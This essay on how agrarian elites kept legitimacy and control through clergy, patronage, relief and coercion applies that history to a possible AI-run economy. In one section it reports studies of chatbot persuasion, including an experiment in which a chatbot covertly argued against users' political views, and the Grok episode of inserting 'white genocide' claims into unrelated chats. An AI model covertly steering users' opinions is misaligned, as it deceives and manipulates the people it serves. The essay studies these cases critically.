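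The Mandate of Heaven protected the social hierarchy better than it protected any dynasty. People read an eclipse as a judgment on the emperor, not on landlords in general, and a victorious rebel, like the founder of the Ming, could claim Heaven had chosen him and leave the hierarchy below him largely intact. Some rebels did challenge that hierarchy. At the end of the Ming, Li Zicheng's followers called for equal landholding and canceling the debts of the poor, and the Taiping later used similar slogans.

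### What a clergy could charge for its support

China had no church with independent authority to declare that an emperor had lost the Mandate. Where religious leaders had such authority, rulers had to bargain with them. Medieval Egypt gives the best quantitative evidence because its harvest depended on the Nile. Too little or too much water could bring hunger and unrest.

Chaney (2013), in *Revolt on the Nile*, compared centuries of Nile flood records with the careers of Egypt's head judges, the country's highest religious authorities. Abnormal floods roughly halved the chance that the ruler would replace the judge. Spending on religious buildings also rose relative to other construction. Chaney concludes that the hunger caused by these floods made the judge more powerful because he could have coordinated a revolt.

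A ruler who would lose L in a revolt should be willing to pay up to (p₁ − p₀)L for the clergy's support, where p₀ is the probability of revolt with that support and p₁ is the probability without it. Suppose these probabilities are 1 and 2 percent in a normal year, and 5 and 25 percent after a bad flood. The most he would pay then rises from 1 percent of L in a normal year to 20 percent after the flood.

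Another explanation is that hungry people became more devout, which would have made the judge more popular whether or not he could lead a revolt. Chaney found no increase in his measure of popular religiosity, but mentions of social unrest became more frequent. It is harder to tell whether rulers kept the judge because they feared him or because they wanted his help calming the crowds, though he could have asked for more in either case.

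Egyptian priests had made such a bargain in writing more than a thousand years earlier. In 196 BC, during a long revolt in the south, they met at Memphis and ordered every temple to set up a statue of the young king Ptolemy V. Their decree, which survives on the Rosetta Stone, lists what he had done for them, including tax relief and a guarantee of the temples' income.

Rulers could take over religious authority themselves instead of making concessions to clergy in return for their support. Miao and colleagues cite research by Marianna Belloc and colleagues, which found that earthquakes in Italian towns between 1000 and 1300 delayed the move to self-government by strengthening leaders who held both religious and political power. A bishop in that position could tell people what God wanted, whereas an earthquake weakened a Chinese emperor because people could take it as a sign that Heaven had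 rejected him. In Russia, Peter the Great replaced the head of the Church with a synod under state supervision in 1721, and soon afterward required priests to report plans for treason that they heard in confession.

Even an independent clergy rarely wanted to abolish ranks. Bishops and abbots were among the largest landlords in England and France, and Gregory VII did not free any of Henry IV's serfs from their lords. Poorer priests were less predictable. John Ball, whom the English rebels of 1381 freed from prison, used the Bible to attack the ranks that his bishops defended. He preached to the rebels on the rhyme "When Adam delved and Eve span, who was then the gentleman?"

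### What chatbots can do to opinions

An AI-run economy would not need priests to deliver a message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI already persuades better than skilled people in written conversation. In the largest experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

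A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. When its instructions emphasized facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

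These people had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opening. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group had a version that quietly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opportunity. The others had an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

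Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion had less effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40 percent of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. But if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it was still only about 0.057 standard deviations for them, so passing remarks were much weaker than an open argument.

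Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the hidden campaign's effect grew over time. Both sets of experiments measured opinions on single policies, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. People may hold more firmly to their ideas about who deserves to rule or be rich.

### From an opinion to a shared creed

A creed has to last, and people have to know that others hold it. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's view by 10 points and 40 percent of any shift is left after a month. If she has one such conversation every month and each works as well as the first, the shift levels off at about 17 points just after a conversation and 7 points just before the next. If the conversations stop, most of the shift is gone within a month or two. Churches dealt with forgetting by holding weekly services and teaching children, and an AI tutor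 could do the same if parents or governments let it.

Private persuasion lacks the public side of ritual. Someone who accepts the owners' wealth after talking to a chatbot does not learn whether her neighbors accept it too. Private acceptance may be enough to keep people quiet, since staying quiet takes no coordination. But people persuaded this way do not get into the habit of professing the belief in front of each other, so a single public scandal might show them how few of the others are convinced.

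Owners of automated firms would also have trouble justifying their position. Adalbero could tell serfs that knights protected them and priests prayed for them. The owners could say that they paid for everyone's income, but if the money came from a tax, voters might reply that the owners had no choice.

If most people took their advice from a single AI system, its owner would have some of the advantages of a state church. The owner could interpret every crisis for everyone on the same day and, like Peter's priests, hear what people said in confidence. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot discreet partly because users who notice persuasion may leave. People without an alternative could not leave so easily, so the owner could argue openly, which worked about ten times as well in their experiment.

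Open persuasion is weaker when people distrust its source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT argued for economists' majority view on policies where participants disagreed with that view. Some participants first read a warning that the chatbot was biased against their side. One version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the opposing party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. An adviser that everyone knows belongs to the ruling owners might always face the same suspicion.

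A single adviser would also be a single point of failure. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed. If everyone relied on the same system, such an episode could work as a signal, as an eclipse did, because everyone would see it at once and know that others had too. They would still need to agree on what it meant, as Confucian villagers did about eclipses.

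Competition among AI advisers is likely unless someone prevents it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, to be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so critics of the owners could afford persuasive AI too. But rival advisers may still share the same views about rank. In 1525 German peasants defended their demands with the Bible that Martin Luther had taught them to read for themselves, and Luther urged the princes to crush them. Competing AI companies might likewise agree on protecting their shareholders' property, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

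Churches could provide criticism from outside those companies. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He had explained his choice of name by pointing to Leo XIII, who defended private property in *Rerum Novarum* (1891) but insisted that employers pay a wage a frugal worker could live on. Leo XIII's position is closer to Adalbero's than to John Ball's, since it accepts that some people own much more than others and includes what they owe in return.

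The pope can speak without an AI company's permission and reach Catholics in almost every country at once. But he has less to bargain with than Gregory VII, who could release armed princes from their oaths, because the owners of an AI-run economy might need very little from the pope's followers. Churches also need money, and in Germany the Catholic Church gets much of its income from a surcharge on its members' income tax, most of which comes from wages. If wages disappeared, the church would depend more on the state or on the people who owned the machines.

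## Support from above as a right and as a favor

Support is a right if everyone in a known category, such as the residents of a parish, can claim it. It is a favor if someone with power can give it to one member of the category and refuse it to another. In Adalbero's scheme, every serf had protection from the knights as a right, and Leo XIII thought employers owed every worker a living wage in the same way. Lords also did favors, such as lending seed to one tenant but not to his neighbor. One test is whether a woman who offends the giver can lose her support while her neighbors keep theirs. Both kinds of support can keep people alive, but people who depend on favors have much more reason to obey the giver.

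### The fair price of bread

The historian E. P. Thompson (1971), in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, objected to historians who explained food riots by hunger alone. He noted that English crowds were often surprisingly orderly. They would stop a wagon or take over a market, sell the grain at a price they considered fair, and hand the money to the owner. In 1766 lace-workers at Honiton took corn from farmers, sold it in the market, and brought back the money and the sacks.

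Thompson concluded that the rioters shared a view of what farmers, millers, bakers and dealers owed the community. He called this view the moral economy of the poor, and thought offenses against it caused riots at least as often as actual want did. His best evidence is that near-starving crowds sometimes punished a dealer by scattering flour along the road or dumping grain in the river, which makes no sense if all they wanted was food.

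The crowds had learned much of this from the government. Under the old market rules, the poor bought their small amounts after a first bell, and large dealers had to wait for a second. In years of shortage, the crown issued a Book of Orders that told magistrates to inspect barns and make farmers send grain to market. The 1630 version also told magistrates to persuade sellers to give the poor a good price. These orders fell out of use during the civil wars of the 1640s, but more than a century later crowds were still going from farm to farm to do the magistrates' old job. Thompson wrote that the authorities were in some measure "the prisoners of the people", because they had endorsed the standard by which the people judged them.

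The right to a fair price lasted only as long as magistrates tolerated the crowds that enforced it. After the French Revolution, the gentry began to see every crowd as seditious, and they had new volunteer troops to use against crowds. In 1800 people in Oxford sold some hampers of butter at a shilling a pound and paid the owner. The city's officials didn't consider this a riot, but the home secretary, the Duke of Portland, told them it was a violent attack on property. He also believed forcing prices down would make the shortage worse. He may have been right, since a town with low prices has trouble attracting grain from elsewhere. Thompson showed that people believed in the right to a fair price, but he left open whether enforcing it fed more of them.

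### Why a tenant might choose the higher rent

Scott's *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) applied the idea in Thompson's article to rents and taxes in Southeast Asia, and started a debate of its own. Scott compared the poorest villagers to a man standing in water up to his neck, whom a ripple could drown (quoted in the New York Review of Books). Someone in that position cares more about how he does in his worst year than about how he does on average.

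Suppose a tenant harvests 100 baskets of rice in three years out of four and 60 in the fourth, and his family needs 45 a year. One landlord takes 25 baskets every year, so the family keeps 75 in a good year but only 35 in a bad one, which is 10 too few. Another landlord takes 40 baskets in a good year and 10 in a bad one, so the family keeps 60 or 50 and always has enough. The second landlord's rent averages 32.5 baskets a year, which is 7.5 baskets, or 30 percent, more than the first one's. The tenant may still prefer it and treat the extra rent as insurance, because a family that runs out of food may have to sell its ox or its land and never recover.

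A family that could safely store ten baskets from a good year would do better with the fixed rent. So the flexible rent appeals only to people who cannot store enough grain or borrow cheaply, or who fear two bad harvests in a row. A public granary would make the second landlord much less appealing.

Scott thought peasants also saw subsistence as a moral claim, which *James Scott*, a profile of his work, describes as a basic social right that elites had to guarantee. They judged a landlord by what he left them as well as by what he took. *Subsistence ethic as a causal factor* (2009) draws out the prediction that changes which violate this ethic make rebellion more likely, and that the amount people lose does not by itself explain rebellion. A fixed tax that officials collect even after a failed harvest should therefore cause more anger than a larger one that they waive when the harvest fails.

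Central Luzon in the Philippines fits the prediction. The political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet found that landlords there had customarily lent tenants rice on easy terms, and that many stopped in the decades before the Second World War. Tenants petitioned and went on strike to get the loans back, and many later joined the Huk rebellion of 1946. But they had also gained weapons and a guerrilla army during the war, so the loss of the loans was not the only cause.

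*Moral Economy in Its Place* argues that "moral economy" was only a convenient label for Scott, whose real aim was to explain what peasants considered fair. On this reading, subsistence matters because people's judgments of their rulers' legitimacy change most sharply around that level.

### Popkin's objection

In *The Rational Peasant* (1979), a study of Vietnam, the political scientist Samuel Popkin replied that villagers planned for their own families and did not trust their neighbors to insure them, because each could hope that others would fill the common store. Better-off families also used their control of village affairs to shift taxes onto the poor and keep the best communal land. In passages collected in *Thought Provokers*, Popkin says that Vietnamese peasant movements were antifeudal and did not try to restore old institutions. He saw them as "a response to new opportunities",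 not as a last resort.

Scott and Popkin disagree less about motives than it may seem, since the tenant who chooses the higher rent is calculating carefully and needs no special love of tradition. They disagree mainly about whether elites provided the insurance and whether people rebelled when they lost it. Popkin gives good reason to doubt that the old village reliably looked after its poor. But the movements he studied had outside organizers, such as religious sects and the Communist Party, which could offer villagers a better deal than their landlords did. Without such organizers, asking the lord to honor an old custom may have been the best villagers could do.

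### Public relief in four societies

Government relief left better records than village custom. The Qing state probably ran the largest grain reserves of any agrarian society. In 1748 the Qianlong emperor lowered the target for its "ever-normal" granaries from about 48 million shi to 34 million. A shi is about 100 liters, so the lower target was about 17 liters of mostly unhusked grain per person for roughly 200 million people, or about two weeks' food. Even this small reserve was useful, because drought seldom struck every province at once. When it struck the area around Beijing in 1743–44, officials fed well over a million people for months, largely with grain from elsewhere. They graded each village's crop loss, listed its poor households, and gave each adult about half a liter of grain a day and each child half that.

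Corruption in the relief system was hard to prevent. In the 1770s, officials in the northwestern province of Gansu reported droughts that had not happened and pocketed money donors had paid for relief grain. The emperor found out in 1781, when he sent troops there and their commanders complained of heavy rain. He had dozens of officials executed. By the 1870s many granaries were empty, and around ten million people died in the northern famine of 1876–79. The dynasty survived for another three decades, and landlords survived longer, so an agrarian order could outlast a terrible failure of relief. Still, Bai's study of harmless tremors suggests that relief did help to keep the peace.

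In Rome the right to grain depended on citizenship and residence, not on need. Gaius Gracchus introduced monthly sales at a low fixed price in 123 BC, and Publius Clodius made the grain free in 58 BC. Julius Caesar found 320,000 men on the list and cut it to 150,000. Augustus later settled on about 200,000, in a city of perhaps a million. Each man got about 33 kilograms of wheat a month, which was more than he could eat but too little for a family. Together the 200,000 men received roughly 80,000 tonnes a year.

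Women, slaves and foreigners could not claim the dole, and neither could citizens who lived outside Rome. Some owners freed their slaves so that the city would feed them. The right to grain did not guarantee a supply. During a shortage in AD 51, a crowd trapped the emperor Claudius in the Forum and pelted him with crusts. According to the biographer Suetonius, Augustus had wanted to abolish the dole but gave up because he was sure some later politician would bring it back to win popularity. If so, even an emperor found it hard to take away a benefit that 200,000 men in his capital shared.

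The English Poor Law of 1601 required each parish to tax its property holders and support its own poor. Spending rose from about £400,000 a year in the 1690s to more than £4 million in 1803, when it was around 2 percent of national income and about one person in nine received some relief. Parishes could remove newcomers who might need help, and the local overseers, often farmers, decided who deserved relief. A laborer therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the farmers, although he could appeal to a magistrate if the overseers refused him. In 1834 Parliament tried to restrict relief for the able-bodied to workhouses, where it wanted conditions to be worse than those of the poorest independent laborer.

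Japanese villagers had no comparable statute and could only appeal to their lords' claim to rule benevolently. The help they got after a bad harvest depended heavily on the lord. The northern domain of Hirosaki, which was deep in debt, shipped rice to Osaka and Edo in 1783 as famine approached. It then lost some 80,000 people, about a third of its population. Matsudaira Sadanobu, the lord of Shirakawa, bought rice from other regions, and reportedly almost nobody starved there.

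Sadanobu soon became the shogun's chief minister and ordered every lord to store 50 koku of rice a year for each 10,000 koku of assessed output, for five years. A koku is about what one person eats in a year. After five years, a domain with one person per koku would have stored about nine days' food. Many people starved again in the 1830s.

### How a favor creates a client

Patronage begins when one person controls something that another needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. A tenant who runs out of food in spring borrows rice from his landlord and repays it with interest after the harvest, which leaves him short again the next spring. The landlord may also be his employer and the only person he knows who can speak to an official. The exchange is unequal because, if the arrangement ended, the tenant could lose his livelihood, while the landlord would lose one tenant out of many.

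A landlord and his tenant don't write down the terms of a favor. If the landlord overlooks a debt after a bad harvest, the tenant may later help at a family wedding, vote as the landlord wishes or testify for him in court. He may do so out of gratitude, but he also knows that the landlord will remember which tenants helped.

Favors are scarce, so clients compete for them. If a landlord has twenty tenants and three good fields, each tenant can improve his chances of getting one by being more loyal than the others or by reporting what they say. Each has a strong tie to the landlord and a reason to distrust the other tenants, whose support he would need in a rent strike.

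The threshold model of revolt shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that the lord not only punishes one defier at random but also withdraws a favor worth F from everyone who defies him. A villager who gains v from defiance and risks a punishment H then needs n others to have joined already, where

n ≥ H/(v − F) − 1.

With H = 100 and v = 40, she needs two others to join her if she receives no favor, four if the favor (F) is worth 20, and nine if it is worth 30. If it is worth 40 or more, she never joins, however many others do. More participants make punishment less likely, but she still loses the favor unless the patron falls. A payment she keeps whatever she does leaves F at zero.

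A patron needs favors he can take back. *Asymmetric networks, clientelism and their impacts* (2023) tested this in rural India, where the law entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid public work a year. Patrons' clients were more likely to get the work, but being a client did not affect a household's chances of getting one-time benefits, such as a housing grant or the card that certifies a family as poor. This fits the idea that patrons prefer to give benefits that soon run out. It also means a legal right can work as a favor if someone local decides who gets it and when.

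Roman patronage was more public. Clients called at a patron's house in the morning, accompanied him through the city and supported him in elections. He helped them in court and gave them food or small sums of money. Most of the evidence comes from patrons themselves or from fairly comfortable clients, such as the poet Martial, who complained that he had to get up early for little reward. Many poor Romans probably had no patron. If each of Rome's 600 or so senators had received 100 callers, that would have been only 60,000 people in a city of a million, though richer commoners must have been patrons too.

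The dole may have loosened these ties, since a citizen on the list did not have to please a senator to eat. It could instead create loyalty on a larger scale, to whoever provided the grain. Clodius won a huge following by making it free, and the emperors made sure people knew it came from them.

### Shared privileges among the powerful

*Violence and Social Orders* (Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, 2009) argues that ties between patrons and clients also helped keep the peace among elites. Few early states had a monopoly on force. Several powerful men each had armed followers, and any of them could start a war. In what the book calls a limited-access order, these men agree to respect each other's privileges, such as land, offices, trading monopolies and the right to form organizations. Keeping everyone else out makes these privileges valuable, which gives each man a reason to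 avoid a war that would put his own at risk.

Suppose two factions could fight over property worth 100, each with an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each then expects to gain 30 from a war, so they will keep the peace if each has privileges worth more than 30 that a war would destroy. If the ruler opens trade and office to everyone, and the value of those privileges falls to 10, war becomes the better choice. On this theory, a ruler may block ordinary people's advancement because he fears his allies, even if he has nothing against the people.

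Fifteenth-century England illustrates both halves of the argument. Lords paid fees to local gentlemen, who wore their lord's badge and brought their own tenants when he called. The arrangement was mostly peaceful while the crown distributed offices and grants in a way the great families could accept. Under Henry VI the crown failed to do this, and the same networks supplied the armies of the Wars of the Roses. The wars replaced kings and killed many lords but did not change the system of social ranks.

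The theory is difficult to test because one can explain peace among elites by saying that their privileges matched their power, and conflict by saying that they no longer did. It also does little to explain why the excluded majority put up with the bargain. At most, it suggests that many of them belonged to some lord's network and received a small share through it.

### Water cisterns in Brazil

We rarely know from history what would have happened if a client had been less dependent. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues tested this in *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022) with an experiment in Brazil's dry northeast. Families there often ask local politicians for private help, and 21 percent of the people surveyed did so in 2012, an election year. About a third of the requests in 2012 and 2013 concerned health care and a quarter concerned water, and politicians granted roughly half of all requests.

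The researchers worked with 1,308 rural households that had no reliable drinking water. They randomly chose 189 groups of neighbors to receive cisterns and left 236 groups without them. Each cistern held 16,000 liters of rain or delivered water and cost about $1,000. Local politicians had no say in who got one, and the nonprofit that built them did not credit the government.

Families in the groups chosen for cisterns became 3 percentage points, or 17 percent, less likely to ask politicians for private favors. Almost the whole effect came from people who had talked with a local politician at least monthly before the campaign, whom Bobonis and colleagues treated as probable clients. These people became 10.9 points, or 38 percent, less likely to ask. The drop was still 7.2 points excluding requests for water, so they also became less likely to ask for other kinds of favors.

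The researchers then matched people to the voting machines they had used, and compared machines in the same building that had different numbers of voters from the chosen households. Each additional voter from these households reduced an incumbent mayor's count by about 0.1 votes. This estimate is much less precise than the one for requests, with a standard error more than half the size of the estimate itself. People in the chosen groups did not think less of the mayor's honesty or competence. Bobonis and colleagues compare votes to insurance premiums and requests to claims. On this view, a family that no longer needs the mayor's insurance stops voting for the mayor in return for it.

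These figures probably understate the effect of having a cistern. After the election, 67.5 percent of the households chosen for cisterns had one, but so did 20.2 percent of the others, because some had got them from other builders. If being chosen mattered only because it got households a cistern, the effect of having one was about twice the effect of being chosen.

Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023), in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, re-examined the data. When they counted only people with more frequent contact with politicians as clients, the evidence that patronage explained the effect was no longer statistically significant. Bobonis and colleagues answered that their results do hold under a stricter definition, and Ma and colleagues found the answer convincing.

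The experiment was too small to show how patrons respond when they lose clients. It added an average of 14 cisterns per municipality, in municipalities with 49,000 people, and few mayors would notice that. The *Online Appendix for "Vulnerability and Clientelism"* builds on an earlier model in which politicians weaken public services for the poor to keep them dependent on favors. If real politicians behave this way, those who rely on patronage will resist any plan to give everyone a cistern.

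### What cash does to political attitudes

Money can make people independent of a patron, but it might also make them grateful to whoever pays it. *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018) examines a Ugandan government program that offered start-up grants to groups of young people. It compares 265 groups selected by lottery with the 270 other eligible groups. The grants were worth nearly $400 per person and had raised earnings by 38 percent after four years. Recipients were no more likely to support the ruling party, and they campaigned and voted slightly more for the opposition. Blattman and colleagues suggest that having their own income freed some recipients from trading votes for favors. They also consider other explanations, such as recipients not knowing that the government had paid for the grants.

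An American experiment made larger payments but found less effect. A nonprofit gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation and little change in political preferences. Richer Americans vote more and are more conservative on economic questions, but the experiment ruled out effects that large from extra income alone.

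OpenResearch's *Key Findings* mentions a few exceptions. Recipients thought somewhat better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. They also felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, toward their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch suspects that recipients were in a better mood. If so, rulers might gain a little goodwill when people receive any steady income, even one the rulers do not control.

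The results of the three experiments are compatible if income changes politics mainly by changing whom people depend on. The Brazilians who were probably clients had a patron to leave, while most of the Americans presumably did not. But the American payments had a known end date and came on top of wages and other benefits. Someone who expects to live on a payment for life may feel quite differently about whoever can stop it.

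### Rich and poor oil states

The closest existing example of a government that does not need its people's work is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. The usual theory is that rulers who do not tax their people need not bargain with them. Some papers on AI draw a gloomier conclusion. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) states that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". It attributes this to the state having no incentive to look after its people, and predicts that AI revenue will have the same effect.

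This was true of Venezuela after its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but not of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Their citizens get free schooling and health care, and for decades many could expect a government job. In Kuwait, about four in five working citizens are on the public payroll.

Much of the difference comes from oil revenue per citizen, which on rough recent figures is more than $40,000 a year in Kuwait but only about $200 in Nigeria. Even if Nigeria's government shared every dollar fairly, it could not make people rich. Bad government matters too, since Venezuela has enormous reserves and was once among the richest countries in Latin America. The Gulf monarchies therefore show that rulers can keep people comfortable without needing their taxes, but not that rulers always will, because these monarchies have few citizens and the ruling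 families want their loyalty in a dangerous region.

The theory is more accurate about political power. No Gulf monarchy lets voters replace its ruler. But the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make governments less democratic. Others, including Michael Ross, have found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

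Local evidence from Brazil is also mixed. Federal grants to its municipalities rise in steps with population, so researchers can compare towns just above and just below a step. An earlier study found that the extra money helped mayors win re-election. *The Political Resource Curse Redux* (2024) found no robust effect on re-election, though with a smaller sample, and its results on corruption were stronger. However, mayors who face auditors and a secret ballot are only distantly comparable to kings, and the study doesn't cover countries without elections.

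Rentier states also differ in how they hand out support. Venezuela relied heavily on favors. In 2004, a list of people who had signed petitions to remove President Hugo Chávez became public. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues found that the earnings of those identified as opponents then fell by about 5 percent. From 2016, the government sold cheap food boxes through neighborhood committees with ties to the ruling party. In the 2018 election, voters could have their benefit cards scanned at stalls the party had set up near polling stations.

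Support in the Gulf comes closer to a right, but only for citizens. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and their permission to stay has traditionally depended on a sponsoring employer. Even citizens often need a well-placed contact to get a permit or a good job, and their citizenship is not entirely secure. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, and with it their claim to many benefits. Many of them were women who had become citizens through marriage.

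### Automatic and revocable income after labor

In a post-labor order, most people would live on support, so it would matter who could withdraw it and from whom. A government could pay every adult the same amount each month under a formula set in law, with no applications and no officials judging who deserves it. Nobody could then punish one person by withholding the payment, and people would be able to refuse other favors, as the Brazilian families with cisterns did. Politicians who depend on patronage would lose some of their power.

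A payment set by formula can still be cut. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he had the power to do so. The size of the dividend has dominated state politics ever since. The next governor won office promising to restore the full payment, much as Augustus expected a later politician to promise to restore the dole if he abolished it.

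Inflation can also take away most of a right's value without anyone repealing it. In 2010 Iran began to pay almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, to make up for higher energy prices. By late 2018 the same payment was worth less than a tenth as much in dollars. The crowds Thompson described cared more about the price of bread than about their income, and people in an AI-run economy might have to do the same if a few owners set the price of housing or electricity.

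Patrons who could revoke support would have a stronger hold over people than most landlords had, because they would lose no output by cutting someone off. They could also use software to reduce a person's payment slightly for each small offense. In the threshold model, F is very large for someone whose whole livelihood is a favor, and she would not gain by defying a patron she expects to survive, however many allies she had.

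Housing and computing power could depend on favor even if cash did not. A family might have a guaranteed income and still live in a company's apartment on a monthly lease. If people relied on AI systems for medical care, legal advice and teaching, they would lose all three when a company closed their account. Some leaders of AI companies have suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead of money. Such a share would be a right if people could use it with any provider, but closer to a favor if one company could suspend it under its terms of service.

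Patrons would still need a reason to want clients. Landlords wanted labor, and senators wanted votes and followers. Machines could replace the labor and the followers, but not the votes. If elections remained real, politicians would have good reason to keep some income discretionary, as the model behind the Brazilian experiment predicts. If elections did not remain real, owners might want only a small circle of loyal people, and everyone else could have neither a right to support nor a patron to ask for it.

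A universal payment would carry a risk for rulers that favors do not. A patron can drop his clients one at a time, and each may blame herself or envy a neighbor who was kept on. A cut in a universal payment would affect everyone on the same day. People would have a signal for when to act, as they did with an eclipse in Qing China, but they would hardly need a doctrine to interpret it.

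## Coercion and the bargaining power of the ruled

A landlord who could drop a disobedient client could usually have him punished as well. Yet agrarian states employed very few people to enforce the law. On the eve of the Revolution, France had about 4,000 mounted rural police, or one for every 7,000 people in the kingdom, compared with about one police officer or gendarme for every 300 people today. So few police could not watch 40,000 parishes, so rulers used methods of coercion that needed little manpower.

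### Coercion with few police

Exemplary punishment means punishing a few offenders severely, usually in public, to frighten everyone else. *Constraining the Samurai* (Steele, Paik and Tanaka 2017) reports that lords in Tokugawa Japan almost always executed the leaders of a protest, even when they granted its demands. Punishing leaders deters revolt more effectively than the random punishment in the threshold model of revolt, where each new rebel makes defiance safer for the others. If the lord always kills whoever started the revolt, the first rebel faces the full penalty however many people follow. A village where nine people in ten would join a revolt may then stay quiet because nobody is willing to begin one.

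By the early nineteenth century some 200 offenses carried the death penalty in England, most of them crimes against property, but judges and the crown spared many of the condemned. The historian Douglas Hay argued that this discretion helped landowners by giving them another favor to grant, since a condemned man's best hope was often a letter from a respectable gentleman.

Historians cannot measure coercion by counting recorded floggings. Alice Rio's *Corporal Punishment at Work in the Early Middle Ages* points out that evidence for the punishment of rural workers in the Frankish kingdoms is richest for the sixth and seventh centuries, when historians think lords oppressed them least. The evidence mostly disappears between the eighth and tenth centuries, even though lords were demanding more from their workers by then.

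Collective liability makes a whole group answer for what each member does. English villagers belonged to tithings, groups of ten or more men that paid a fine if they failed to produce a member accused of a crime. Tokugawa officials put households into groups of about five, whose members had to help each other pay the rice tax and report each other's offenses. Neighbors notice things that no steward could, and a shared penalty gives them a reason to act on what they notice. Steele and colleagues agree with Vlastos that such shared duties also made protest easier to organize.

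Rulers also tried to keep peasants where they were. Russian serfs needed their lord's permission to leave the estate, but Alessandro Stanziani's *The Institutions of Serfdom* notes that the law code of 1649 punished lords who took in runaway peasants and set no penalty for the peasants themselves. Large landowners were notorious for luring workers away from smaller ones, so the law was partly a way to limit competition for labor among landowners.

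The Russian state left most of the enforcement of serfdom to landlords. According to Broadstreet's *Serfdom, the State, and the Problem of Enforcement*, an owner had to find his own runaways and sue whoever was sheltering them. Some owners found this so troublesome that they sold their rights to a third party, who tried to collect the fines. The historian Andrey Gornostaev counts more than 300,000 runaways between 1727 and 1742, which Broadstreet takes as a sign that enforcement was spotty. Russia had roughly 15 million people at the time, so although the owners' losses were serious, only about 2 percent of the population ran away in those sixteen years.

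Many lords were also judges. An English villein who missed harvest work, or whose daughter married without permission, answered for it in the manor court, where the lord's steward presided and the lord kept the fines. The jurors were villagers who declared the custom of the manor, so the court also restrained the lord to some extent. Russian lords faced fewer restraints. From 1760 a lord could have a troublesome serf sent to Siberia, and the state counted the man toward the recruits the lord owed the army.

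### Daily discipline on a Russian estate

In *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), the historian Steven Hoch examined how serfdom worked day to day in Petrovskoe, a village in Tambov province owned by the princely Gagarin family. *The world of the mir* (2018), a blogger's summary of the book, describes three-generation households headed by the oldest man, the patriarch. Patriarchs ate the best food, arranged the marriages of everyone in the household, and often stopped working in the fields at around 50. A small group of them, the elders, ran the village commune, which collected taxes and decided whom to send to the army.

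The elders' most powerful weapon was choosing who went to the army. Service lasted 25 years, and families thought of it as a death sentence. The elders mostly sent men they considered criminals or too rebellious. They could also send men from small, poor households, some of which had broken away from a patriarch's control. Flogging was common. Serfs stole from each other as well as from the manor, and they readily informed on one another. Petrovskoe had only one revolt in the nineteenth century, against a particularly hated draft.

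The landlord needed few overseers because the patriarchs did much of their work. Stanziani, in *Labor and Dependence on Russian Estates*, credits Hoch with showing that owners could exploit serf labor this way while spending very little on supervision. The patriarchs benefited from the system, and a young man who put up with it could expect to become a patriarch if he lived long enough. James Scott thought that people might sincerely accept a low position if they expected to hold power one day, and the young men of Petrovskoe met that condition unusually well.

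Hoch studied one large estate with careful records, and owners of smaller estates may have relied less on elders. His findings still help explain why so few police were enough. Most of the coercion a serf experienced came from people he knew, including his own father, and he would have had to defy them before he could revolt against the landlord.

### What rulers needed from their subjects

The ruled have bargaining power because they can withhold labor, taxes and military service, and can destroy public order. At Petrovskoe the landlord's need for labor sometimes worked in poor serfs' favor. His officials made the elders help small households because households with too few workers farmed inefficiently. The elders were reluctant because those households threatened their authority. Broadstreet reports that landlords on other estates required every serf to contribute to a granary for bad years.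 They also made sure that serfs kept farming. In 1831, Ivan Titov had to pay three silver rubles for letting his fields lie fallow.

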